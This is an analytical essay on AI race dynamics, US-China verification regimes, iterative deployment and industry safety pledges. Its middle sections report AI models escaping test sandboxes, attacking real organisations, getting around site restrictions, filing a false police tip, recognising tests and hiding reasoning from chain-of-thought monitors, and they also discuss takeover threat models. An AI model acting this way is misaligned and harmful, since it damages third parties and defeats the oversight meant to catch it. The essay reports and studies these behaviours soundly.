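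It is much less clear that a few months' lead would decide who rules the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to make those irrelevant, it is unclear why the US would still control it. Amodei's answer would presumably be recursive self-improvement, which could turn a small lead into an enormous one. But he also says this process could outrun people's ability to control AI, so racing would be most dangerous when a lead mattered most.

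*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a ChinAI newsletter post, questions whether the contest will be decided within a couple of years. It points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic's paper looks to 2028. A forecast can be off by a year or two and still be broadly right, but if the contest turns out to be long, a country that sacrifices safety for a few months' advantage will gain very little.

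Amodei wants the US to have a lead so that it has time to be careful, but President Trump treats the lead as a reason to carry on. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said he wanted to keep the lead "because whoever wins AI wins", and suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. Two weeks later, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, he said that the US would not slow down. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason for not cooperating with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

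### The case against racing

The 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI* disputes the view that racing serves a powerful country's own interests. It argues that racing has greater downsides than its supporters admit, including a higher risk of nuclear conflict and a lower chance that safety research will work. It also argues that the benefit of winning is doubtful, because the winner might not be able to dominate the losers completely. According to the paper, international cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, should deliver most of the promised benefits of racing at much lower risk.

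If the winner of the AI race could not dominate the world, a Chinese victory would be less terrible than Amodei fears, and there would be less reason to race to prevent it. If the winner could, China has as much to fear from an American victory as the US has from a Chinese one, and would have a strong motive to stop the US from winning.

China could act on that motive by stealing AI secrets or sabotaging its rivals' work. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that AI companies would find it enormously difficult to protect their secrets from a determined state. Spies can bribe or threaten employees, break into networks or plant surveillance tools in hardware before it is delivered. A country that raced ahead might therefore help its rival advance too. A state could also sabotage a rival's training by corrupting the data, or damage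 its chips with malicious software.

The most extreme possibility is a military attack. If Amodei is right that powerful AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent, a country about to lose its deterrent would have a reason to strike while it still worked. This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has shown that China plans such a strike. Attacking a nuclear power would be an act of desperation, and a small lead seems unlikely to provoke it. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. That could be true once the advantage was secure, but the most dangerous period would be before then, when China could see the advantage coming and still act to prevent it.

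### Whether the US and China could check each other

In January Amodei saw no way to enforce an agreement with authoritarian countries, though his September plan ends with an attempt to reach one. Anthropic has discussed a kind of multinational slowdown that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes as an extremely complex form of arms control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys ways for countries to check that nobody is secretly breaking such an agreement.

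*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the US and China lead a coalition that limits the computation anyone may use to train a model and tracks AI chips to enforce the limit. The agreement would also restrict dangerous research but let people keep using today's AI. Its proponents accept that the US would give up its technological lead.

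Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety think governments could start with human inspectors, without waiting for new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question employees, visit data centres, and read but not change internal messages, code and work logs. AI companies already record much of this information for their own purposes, and inspectors could use AI to search it for signs of cheating.

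The inspectors would look first at the jobs using the most computing power, to see whether AI systems were doing research on building better AI. They could limit how long AI agents worked without supervision and forbid the agents to start training runs. They could also measure how much a model improved during the later stages of training, and check whether it was being trained in, for example, medicine or hacking. Governments would look for secret projects by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips that companies had declared, and by checking satellite images and electricity use for signs of undeclared data centres.

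A determined government might still cheat. Choussat and Khoja acknowledge that a state could fool automatic monitors by extracting secret keys from chips or using lasers to alter their data. Human inspectors would help, but they would depend heavily on the company's own records, and a company might pass off forbidden research as safety work. The count of chips could be wrong too. According to Anthropic, US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. The case shows that sales records can mislead, though it happened without inspectors in place, and a joint system might miss less. As training methods improve, a secret project will also need fewer chips to do something dangerous.

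Inspectors would only have to catch projects big enough to overtake everyone else, early enough for the others to respond. A lead helps, because a country that cheats from seven months behind has to stay hidden for longer before it gets ahead. But inspections would also shrink that lead by showing Chinese officials how American companies work. Choussat and Khoja reply that China can steal most of those companies' secrets anyway. If so, the US has less to lose from inspections, but its lead is also less secure than Anthropic hopes.

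American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases for more than two decades and counted nuclear warheads by hand. The comparison with AI is limited because code is harder to count than warheads, but the inspections show that countries can inspect each other without trusting each other. The two countries also had roughly comparable arsenals when they agreed to the inspections, which counts against the idea that a large American lead offers the best conditions for a deal.

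### What Beijing and Chinese developers have said

China objected to Amodei's September plan, which asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling. China's commerce ministry called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026). The state-run Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and to shut China out of global decisions about the technology. These are objections to a slowdown designed to keep China behind, so they are little evidence of whether Beijing would accept equal limits on both countries.

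There are some signs that China might discuss the risks of AI. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the talks as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington issued no matching statement. Tsinghua CISS, a university security research centre in Beijing, thinks leading developers in both countries are moving towards agreement that AI safety matters, and mentions DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. Anthropic agrees that more Chinese researchers are worried, but says that safety practice in China still lags behind.

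A government can state concern without acting on it, and one that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader. But Amodei's claim that China would keep going is also untested. As long as Trump refuses to cooperate, nobody will find out whether China would accept equal limits with proper inspections.

### Racing, export controls or a deal

The fear of Chinese domination supports export controls better than it supports the other two policies, because export controls slow China down without making American AI more dangerous. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) calls chip sales to China a greater threat to the American lead than a state safety law, and says that Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. The controls encourage China to make its own chips, and the Straits Times reports that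 Chinese developers are designing models to run on those chips. But Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Export controls could therefore work for some years, though they also make China more suspicious of any slowdown that America proposes.

Export controls on chips do not give an American company a reason to build advanced AI, since a government could keep chips from China while making its own companies slow down. The argument for staying ahead of China is about which countries lead, and no single company decides that. If Anthropic stopped, the American lead might shrink, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be ahead of their Chinese rivals. The fear of China taking the lead is a better objection to every American company stopping for good than to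 one of them stopping now.

The argument also supports negotiating while the US is ahead, because a lead gives some protection if China cheats. That protection is useful only if the US offers a deal that limits its own companies too. Waiting for a lead of 12 to 24 months would be risky, since China might become more hostile and AI more dangerous in the meantime.

Racing to stay ahead of China has the weakest support of the three reasons. It would be easier to defend if China were about to overtake the US and had turned down equal, verifiable limits. In late 2026 China was six to nine months behind and facing tighter chip controls, and Trump had ruled out cooperation before anyone could find out whether China would accept such limits.

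## Making AI safe by building it in steps

Getting ahead of a careless company, or of China, protects people only if whoever gets ahead can make advanced AI safe. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Many developers think they will learn how by building AI. They train a model somewhat stronger than the last, test it, release it with restrictions, look for failures, fix what they find and start on the next. Passenger flight became safe in much the same way, as investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed their aircraft.

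Unlike the arguments about rivals, this one could give a developer a reason to build even if it had no competitors.

### The case for learning by building

OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that society needs time to contend with each successive level of AI capability and work out how to live with it. He traces the idea to GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI was nervous about releasing. The worry turned out to be misplaced, but it led the company to release its models in steps. He also wants people to use each model to prepare for the dangers of stronger ones, for example by securing important software. He does not present this as OpenAI's only safety strategy, and he expects periods when the company will have to solve serious problems before going further.

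Anthropic's version is more about research than release. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that a major reason it exists is its belief that safety researchers have to work on frontier models. It argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. It also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them could prove it. It acknowledged a difficult trade-off, because this safety research could also bring dangerous technology sooner.

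Learning by building works only under four conditions. Failures must come to light, and people must survive them. A fix that works on one model must also work on stronger ones, and developers must fix faults as fast as new capabilities produce them. Aviation largely met these conditions. People notice when an airliner crashes, and even after the worst crash, engineers can learn from what went wrong.

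### Failures that took months to find

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real organisations during hacking exercises, in test environments that gave them internet access by mistake. The earliest cases it then knew of dated from April, but in September it disclosed one from January. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its intended target and tried eight times to leave the exercise. When it could not, it found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, took control of it with a password it found there and viewed one person's private information. Anthropic was less worried by this attack than by the others because the model had tried to stop first.

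In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the risk of sabotage by the same model at "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The January attack does not disprove this rating, since the model's reasoning treated the victim as part of the exercise. But when Anthropic made the assessment, it did not know that an early version of the model had attacked a real organisation.

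More cases were reported in October. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude models submitted a real government form, exploited a flaw in a university's server and obtained data that public agencies charge for. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

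These failures did come to light, which counts in favour of learning by building. Anthropic could reconstruct what had happened from records the models left, and it has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigate the four attacks independently. But a developer that takes months to notice a failure may by then have trained a stronger model with the same fault.

Another weakness of deliberate tests is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test. For this reason, Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 out of a document that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in 2025. The model's output had often described the scenarios as looking like tests, so the company did not trust its behaviour in them as a guide to real situations.

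Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed some more encouraging results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, scores on Anthropic's automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, fall as models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that models' growing awareness of tests makes these scores harder to interpret. Larger models may score lower because they behave better or because they are better at noticing tests.

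Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes out before answering. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise these steps during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls this monitoring the company's primary bet for checking whether alignment has worked, but reports that it can rely on the method less and less. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down. Kaplan accepts that stronger models can do more reasoning out of sight, but thinks developers can still catch specific kinds of misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment, if they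 make the monitoring models stronger as well.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A developer that can't measure these abilities can't be sure how large a step it has taken with a new model.

### Why the damage has been small

Nobody is known to have died in any of these incidents. The Philadelphia police's systems marked the false tip as spam, and it never reached the department's crime centre. People have survived the failures so far easily, partly because the models weren't capable of much greater harm, but each new generation is more capable.

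The attacks on outside organisations happened during pre-release testing, which is supposed to keep a dangerous model's failures inside the laboratory. Anthropic was running the models without the filters and monitoring it normally adds before public release.

Companies also use new models internally before releasing them to the public. Anthropic's staff were the first to use Opus 4.6, for work that included training models and securing systems. Restrictions on public release don't cover this stage, when a model with bad goals could distort safety research or corrupt its successors' training data. In its February assessment, Anthropic wrote that serious sabotage would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight, though it would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. Kaplan has since suggested that developers wait before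 using a new frontier model internally to build the next one.

Better defences could make later failures easier to survive. Pachocki considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect computer systems and stop rogue agents. He thinks there is now only a short time to secure critical systems with the best available models. But those models already exist, so defenders can start without stronger ones. Training stronger models quickly also gives defenders less time to finish, and Pachocki warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness.

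### Whether fixes carry over

After the October incidents, Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations and built systems to detect similar behaviour automatically. A Russian news article, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), reports that these systems blocked all the described episodes when the company tested them. This is encouraging for those episodes, but the company already knew what to look for, so the test doesn't show whether the systems would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

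Most of the incidents happened because a model could not finish a task as instructed and looked for a way round the obstacle. Several models, for instance, used free link-shortening services to get past a limit on the length of web addresses. Developers can block each workaround once they know about it, but a stronger model may find ones that nobody has thought of. Anthropic is also reviewing its training environments so that they don't reward models for getting round restrictions. This seems more likely to last than blocking individual workarounds, because it deals with the cause.

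Pachocki describes two main ways of training a model to be aligned, and both have trouble with new situations. In one, an AI judge checks the model's actions against a written set of principles and rewards the model for following them. This works well on average, but it depends on whether the training covered the right situations. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face still obeyed a limit against manipulating people, but they did other things that went against the spirit of their training. The other approach steers the model towards examples of good behaviour in the text it learns from. Its effect can weaken if developers then train the model hard to achieve very difficult goals, because the model may learn to distort good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

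Some methods have carried over to stronger models. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed on much weaker models. People compare a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer. Anthropic says it could not have developed several of its later methods without this one. Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

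Anthropic says that many of the behaviours in its hacking incidents "have changed considerably" from one generation of models to the next, and offers this as a reason to be less worried. But if behaviour changes that much, researchers can learn less about a new model from tests of its predecessor.

### Whether safety work can keep up

In November METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks analysing the company's internal data and found as much progress on benchmarks, or standard tests, in the past year as in the previous two. The researchers confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, and believed that AI's help with the research explained much of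 the acceleration. The estimate may overstate overall progress, because it covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

If the rate of AI progress doubled, a safety fix that takes six months to develop would arrive after what used to be a year's worth of progress. Safety researchers would have to work twice as fast to avoid falling further behind.

OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. This could succeed, but developers would be relying on possibly misaligned systems to help align stronger ones, and one kind of sabotage Anthropic worries about is AI distorting safety research. Alignment is also harder to grade than programming. Pachocki notes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, so automation may speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

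Pachocki is not confident that alignment will keep up. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". This judgement carries weight because he directs research at a company that would profit from continuing.

### The objection that there is only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that learning by building will fail with the most dangerous systems. Developers can learn from a system's failure as long as people can still switch it off and repair the damage. But if AI keeps improving, somebody will eventually build a system that could overpower humanity, and if it has the wrong goals and acts on them, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. Developers therefore have to learn everything they need from weaker systems, and those lessons have to work the first time on a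 different, more powerful one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

Tests of weaker systems can also mislead. A weak system with hostile goals does best to cooperate if it knows it would lose a fight, and one with good goals will cooperate too, so good behaviour does not show which goals a system has. Anthropic accepted much of this in 2023, when it warned that alignment might be essentially unsolvable, and that this scenario could look like an optimistic one until someone had built very powerful AI. Pachocki likewise says that future AIs must keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

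The usual reply is that if developers take small steps, the first system people cannot control will be only slightly more capable than the last one they can, and will be trained in nearly the same way. Misaligned systems may also be bad at judging when they can overpower humanity, so some would probably try too early and give people a warning. Whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on the defences around the system, including other AI systems that monitor it, and developers could strengthen those defences before taking the next step.

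This reply shows that what developers learn from weaker systems is relevant to the first system that could take over, but not that they will have learned enough. It also relies on the steps being small, while Pachocki expects that the next few years could bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the past three. Early warnings are also less likely if models are getting better at recognising when people are watching them.

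Smaller steps help much only if the risk per step falls by a larger factor than the number of steps rises. Suppose one large step beyond the point of human control carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. If a developer divides it into four steps that each carry a 5% chance, the total is still 18.5%. But if a step a quarter of the size is only a sixteenth as dangerous, because each system is more like the one before, each carries a 1.25% chance and the total falls to 4.9%. The case for learning by building depends on something like the second scenario. That scenario is plausible, since surprises tend to grow as researchers move further from what they have tested, but nobody has measured how risk changes with step size for AI.

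Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he objects that Amodei asserts with little argument that competent engineering and moderate caution will also be enough for superintelligence. The incidents of 2026 cannot settle this dispute, because none involved a system that could have taken over.

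### What researchers can learn from existing models

Anthropic's claim that safety research needs frontier models was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. If he is right, safety researchers have plenty to study before they need a more capable model.

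According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder wants companies to use extra time to operate more reliably, test models for longer, and improve alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Researchers could do nearly all of this with models they already have.

On the other side, Pachocki writes that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally gone together with progress in AI as a whole. Nobody could monitor a chain of thought, for example, until models reasoned in writing. This suggests that a permanent halt would eventually prevent some useful discoveries. But much of the work he proposes next could start on existing models, including training monitors that look at a model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning.

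*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts Anthropic's position with that of critics who call it an excuse to build more capable AI for profit and status. Whatever the motive, whether safety research needs more capable AI depends on the kind of research. Researchers need a stronger model to test whether a fix carries over to it, but they can study why models get round restrictions, and build better monitors, using current models, which already show the problem. Checking that the newest model is safe requires that model, but the check would be unnecessary if nobody had built it.

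A developer can also build a model for research without selling it. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

### Computing power saved up during a pause

Some opponents of a pause think it would make the eventual steps larger. Factories would keep producing computer chips while developers trained no stronger models, and developers could use all those chips at once when the pause ended. The next model might then be far stronger than the last, with no intermediate models to learn from. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument and claims that alignment research needs larger models.

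Suppose that every year the supply of chips triples and better algorithms make each chip three times as useful. After a two-year pause, developers would have nine times as many chips. If research on algorithms had continued, each chip would also be nine times as useful, so the next model could use the equivalent of 81 times as much computing power. If that research had stopped too, the next model could use nine times as much.

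Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, more than the size of training runs, has driven the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold for regulation in California's AI safety law. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs grow very little, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

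If so, a stockpile of chips would contribute less to a jump than the argument assumes. But a pause that limited only the size of training runs would let companies keep improving their algorithms, the main source of progress. They might either build stronger models within the limit or save the improvements until the pause ended. To prevent a jump, a pause would also have to restrict research on algorithms, especially research done by AI systems.

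Limiting large training runs would slow some of that research anyway. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some techniques help much more at large scale. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. Researchers confined to small runs might not notice how good it was until the limits ended, and discovering it then would add to the jump. Davidson thinks dependence on scale is probably not a major brake on AI-driven progress.

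A pause need not end in a jump. A critic who commented on the forum post agreed that a sudden jump is more likely if governments stop development temporarily and then remove every limit. Governments could instead raise the limits gradually and require tests at each level, which would bring back the small steps. The harder problem is that a pause could collapse before anyone did this. The stored-computing argument is therefore a good reason to avoid a pause that is likely to collapse, but a much weaker reason to avoid a slowdown that governments can maintain.

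### Building in steps at a slower speed

Even if the case for learning by building is correct, it supports building in steps, not building at any particular speed. A developer that waits an extra six months between models can still learn from each one, and will probably learn more because it has more time to find failures like the January attack, which took about eight months to surface. Fear of rivals may be a separate reason to go faster.

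In February Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment "to date" passed a societal cost-benefit test. It considered the current risks low and thought that staying in business at the frontier let it do useful things. A conclusion about existing models does not justify building the next model, especially if that model arrives sooner and its developers understand it less well.

Companies have begun to slow down a little. OpenAI shelved one model in September after it fell short in alignment tests. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues, so the company will make up some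 of the delay. Amodei says Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January.

Pachocki has proposed tying the speed of AI development to safety. Each company would set a limit based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other measurements. It would not pass the limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but thinks pretraining loss is a poor basis for a limit, because later training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), which indicates a more advanced model, but it scored lower on an index of capabilities (137 against 149). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan would combine several measures,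 including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and bring in outside auditors.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Companies would report how they use their chips, and independent auditors would check these reports. In one example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%, leaving much more for serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay rapid recursive self-improvement by about a year. They think this delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting. Governments would have to lift such a cap gradually, because a company that went from 19% back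 to 64% overnight would more than triple the computing power behind its capabilities research.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In 2023 the company set a stricter standard for itself, to act as if this might be true until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. By Anthropic's own account, the worst scenarios may look harmless until very powerful systems exist, so a company that waits for proof that safe AI is impossible may get it too late to stop.

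## A careful developer can change how others behave

A careful developer could make AI safer without winning the race if it made its rivals more careful. Amodei says this idea led to the founding of Anthropic. He and his co-founders hoped to reduce the risk from other companies' models as well as their own, through what he calls a "race to the top". In this race, a company shows that it can behave responsibly and still succeed, so that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to do the same. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

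A company could have this influence if rivals copy its practices, governments heed it when they write laws, or cautious employees shape its models from inside. If rivals are copying it, we would expect them to adopt a practice soon after the company does and keep it when it becomes expensive. If governments are heeding it, we would expect them to pass laws that bind companies that would not have acted voluntarily. If cautious employees are shaping its models, there should be cases where they changed or delayed a model at real cost to the company. In each case, the change counts as the company's influence only if it would not have happened anyway.

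Amodei describes how recruiting can lead other companies to copy a responsible practice. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and many came because of such a practice. He asks new recruits to mention the practice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always take more interest in it after a few recruits do so. Zvi Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. Outsiders cannot check Amodei's account, because he calls the practice only "practice X" and names no company that adopted it.

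### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had studied AI risk for almost seven years, to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should behave. His public essay explaining the decision is the fullest account of how someone worried about AI risk can decide to work for a frontier developer.

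Carlsmith thinks frontier companies can do some useful things that few others can. They can set good standards for testing dangerous models, do alignment research on the newest systems and publish it, show the public alarming behaviour by models, and support regulation or a pause with the authority of people who build the technology. He expects Anthropic to do these things more often than its competitors, and thinks the benefits outweigh the harm from its contribution to the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He is wary of any argument for the company that relies on it doing these things even when they would badly damage its business.

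He concedes much to the company's critics. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percent chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing or helping to cause extinction or a complete loss of human control. He believes no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and the best plan he knows is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. He does not think medical and economic benefits justify the present risk, and says that only the prospect of someone else building superintelligence could. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try to build it.

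These views are consistent with taking the job, because Carlsmith was deciding only where to work. As he says, he could do good at a company that does more harm than good overall. Anthropic's leaders cannot use that defence, since they decide whether the company keeps building. His essay therefore supports working at Anthropic more than it supports Anthropic's decision to build.

Carlsmith's own project also shows a limit on what employees can do. A better description of how Claude should behave helps only if Claude follows it, and he has some sympathy for the objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that would disobey any such document. He negotiated the freedom to write publicly about AI in general, but he needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything about his work there.

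Several readers questioned Carlsmith's decision to accept shares in Anthropic. One said that a person who evaluates Claude's character should not stand to lose a fortune by finding that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, especially for the company's leaders, but said he would accept the shares for now, partly to donate money and partly for his own security and his family, and might give them up later. An Anthropic employee replied that the value of their shares hardly affected their decisions, and that colleagues' opinions and a secure, high-status job were stronger pressures. Another reader doubted that people can tell what influences them.

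One reader replied that many Anthropic employees seem to share Carlsmith's fears, but that those fears do not appear to guide the company's lobbying. The reader urged employees to press Anthropic's policy staff and leaders to voice these fears to politicians and the public.

### Safety grades in mid-2026

If careful companies were leading others to improve, safety practices across the industry should be getting better. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives some evidence on whether they are. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The last column covers the companies' plans and research for preventing the worst outcomes.

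| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Anthropic came first, which supports its claim to be more careful than its rivals. But of the eight companies the experts graded both times, four did worse and only Meta did better. Half a year is a short period, and the panel included outspoken critics of the race, such as Krueger. Strict grading could explain low marks more easily than it could explain a decline.

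The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some companies had made pausing depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

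Amodei had anticipated this danger. In a June 2025 article, covered in CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted disclosure policies similar to Anthropic's, which is some evidence of copying. He added that as models became more powerful, companies might lose their incentive to disclose so much, and that the law might have to require it. A year later Anthropic was among the companies retreating from their promises, and rivals can use a leading developer's retreat as an excuse to lower their own standards.

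Some practices did spread. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks or updated old ones. But legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so the law may have influenced the other companies more than Anthropic's example did.

### What Amodei proposed in the autumn

The two pacing essays were Anthropic's most ambitious attempt to change the industry. In the first, on 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The later steps of his plan needed cooperation from others. He noted that some kinds of coordination between competitors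 raise legal problems and would require government support.

In the second essay, on 30 November, he set out five principles for a federal law, which UA.News describes in detail. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test models and could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators.

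The fourth principle limits recursive self-improvement. At first, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model to help build its successors, and a government agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. Under the fifth principle, the law would slow frontier development more generally. Amodei would prefer to do this by banning companies from training or deploying models above capability levels set by an agency until they had suitable safeguards.

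Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen this over time. If a company trains a frontier model every 120 days and the wait delays the next one by its full length, a 14-day wait would make each cycle about 12% longer, and a 90-day wait would make it 75% longer. The real delay would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Anthropic's wait, along with its decision to postpone its next training run, sets an example without setting the company back much.

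### How other companies responded

Altman's response is the clearest case of a rival copying Anthropic. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he called employee-like access for evaluators a good idea and said OpenAI would grant it too. He also said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, so Amodei may have sped up a change that was already coming. Mowshowitz found that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised.

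Musk endorsed the essay but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow down. He suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not address the danger that worries Amodei most, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support, but Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier developers use, did not. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he has dismissed the risks as overblown. Two days after the essay appeared, he took a call from President Trump on stage at a conference, and Trump told the audience that the fear of AI was "a hoax". Nvidia would sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down, so Amodei's example gives Huang little reason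 to change his mind.

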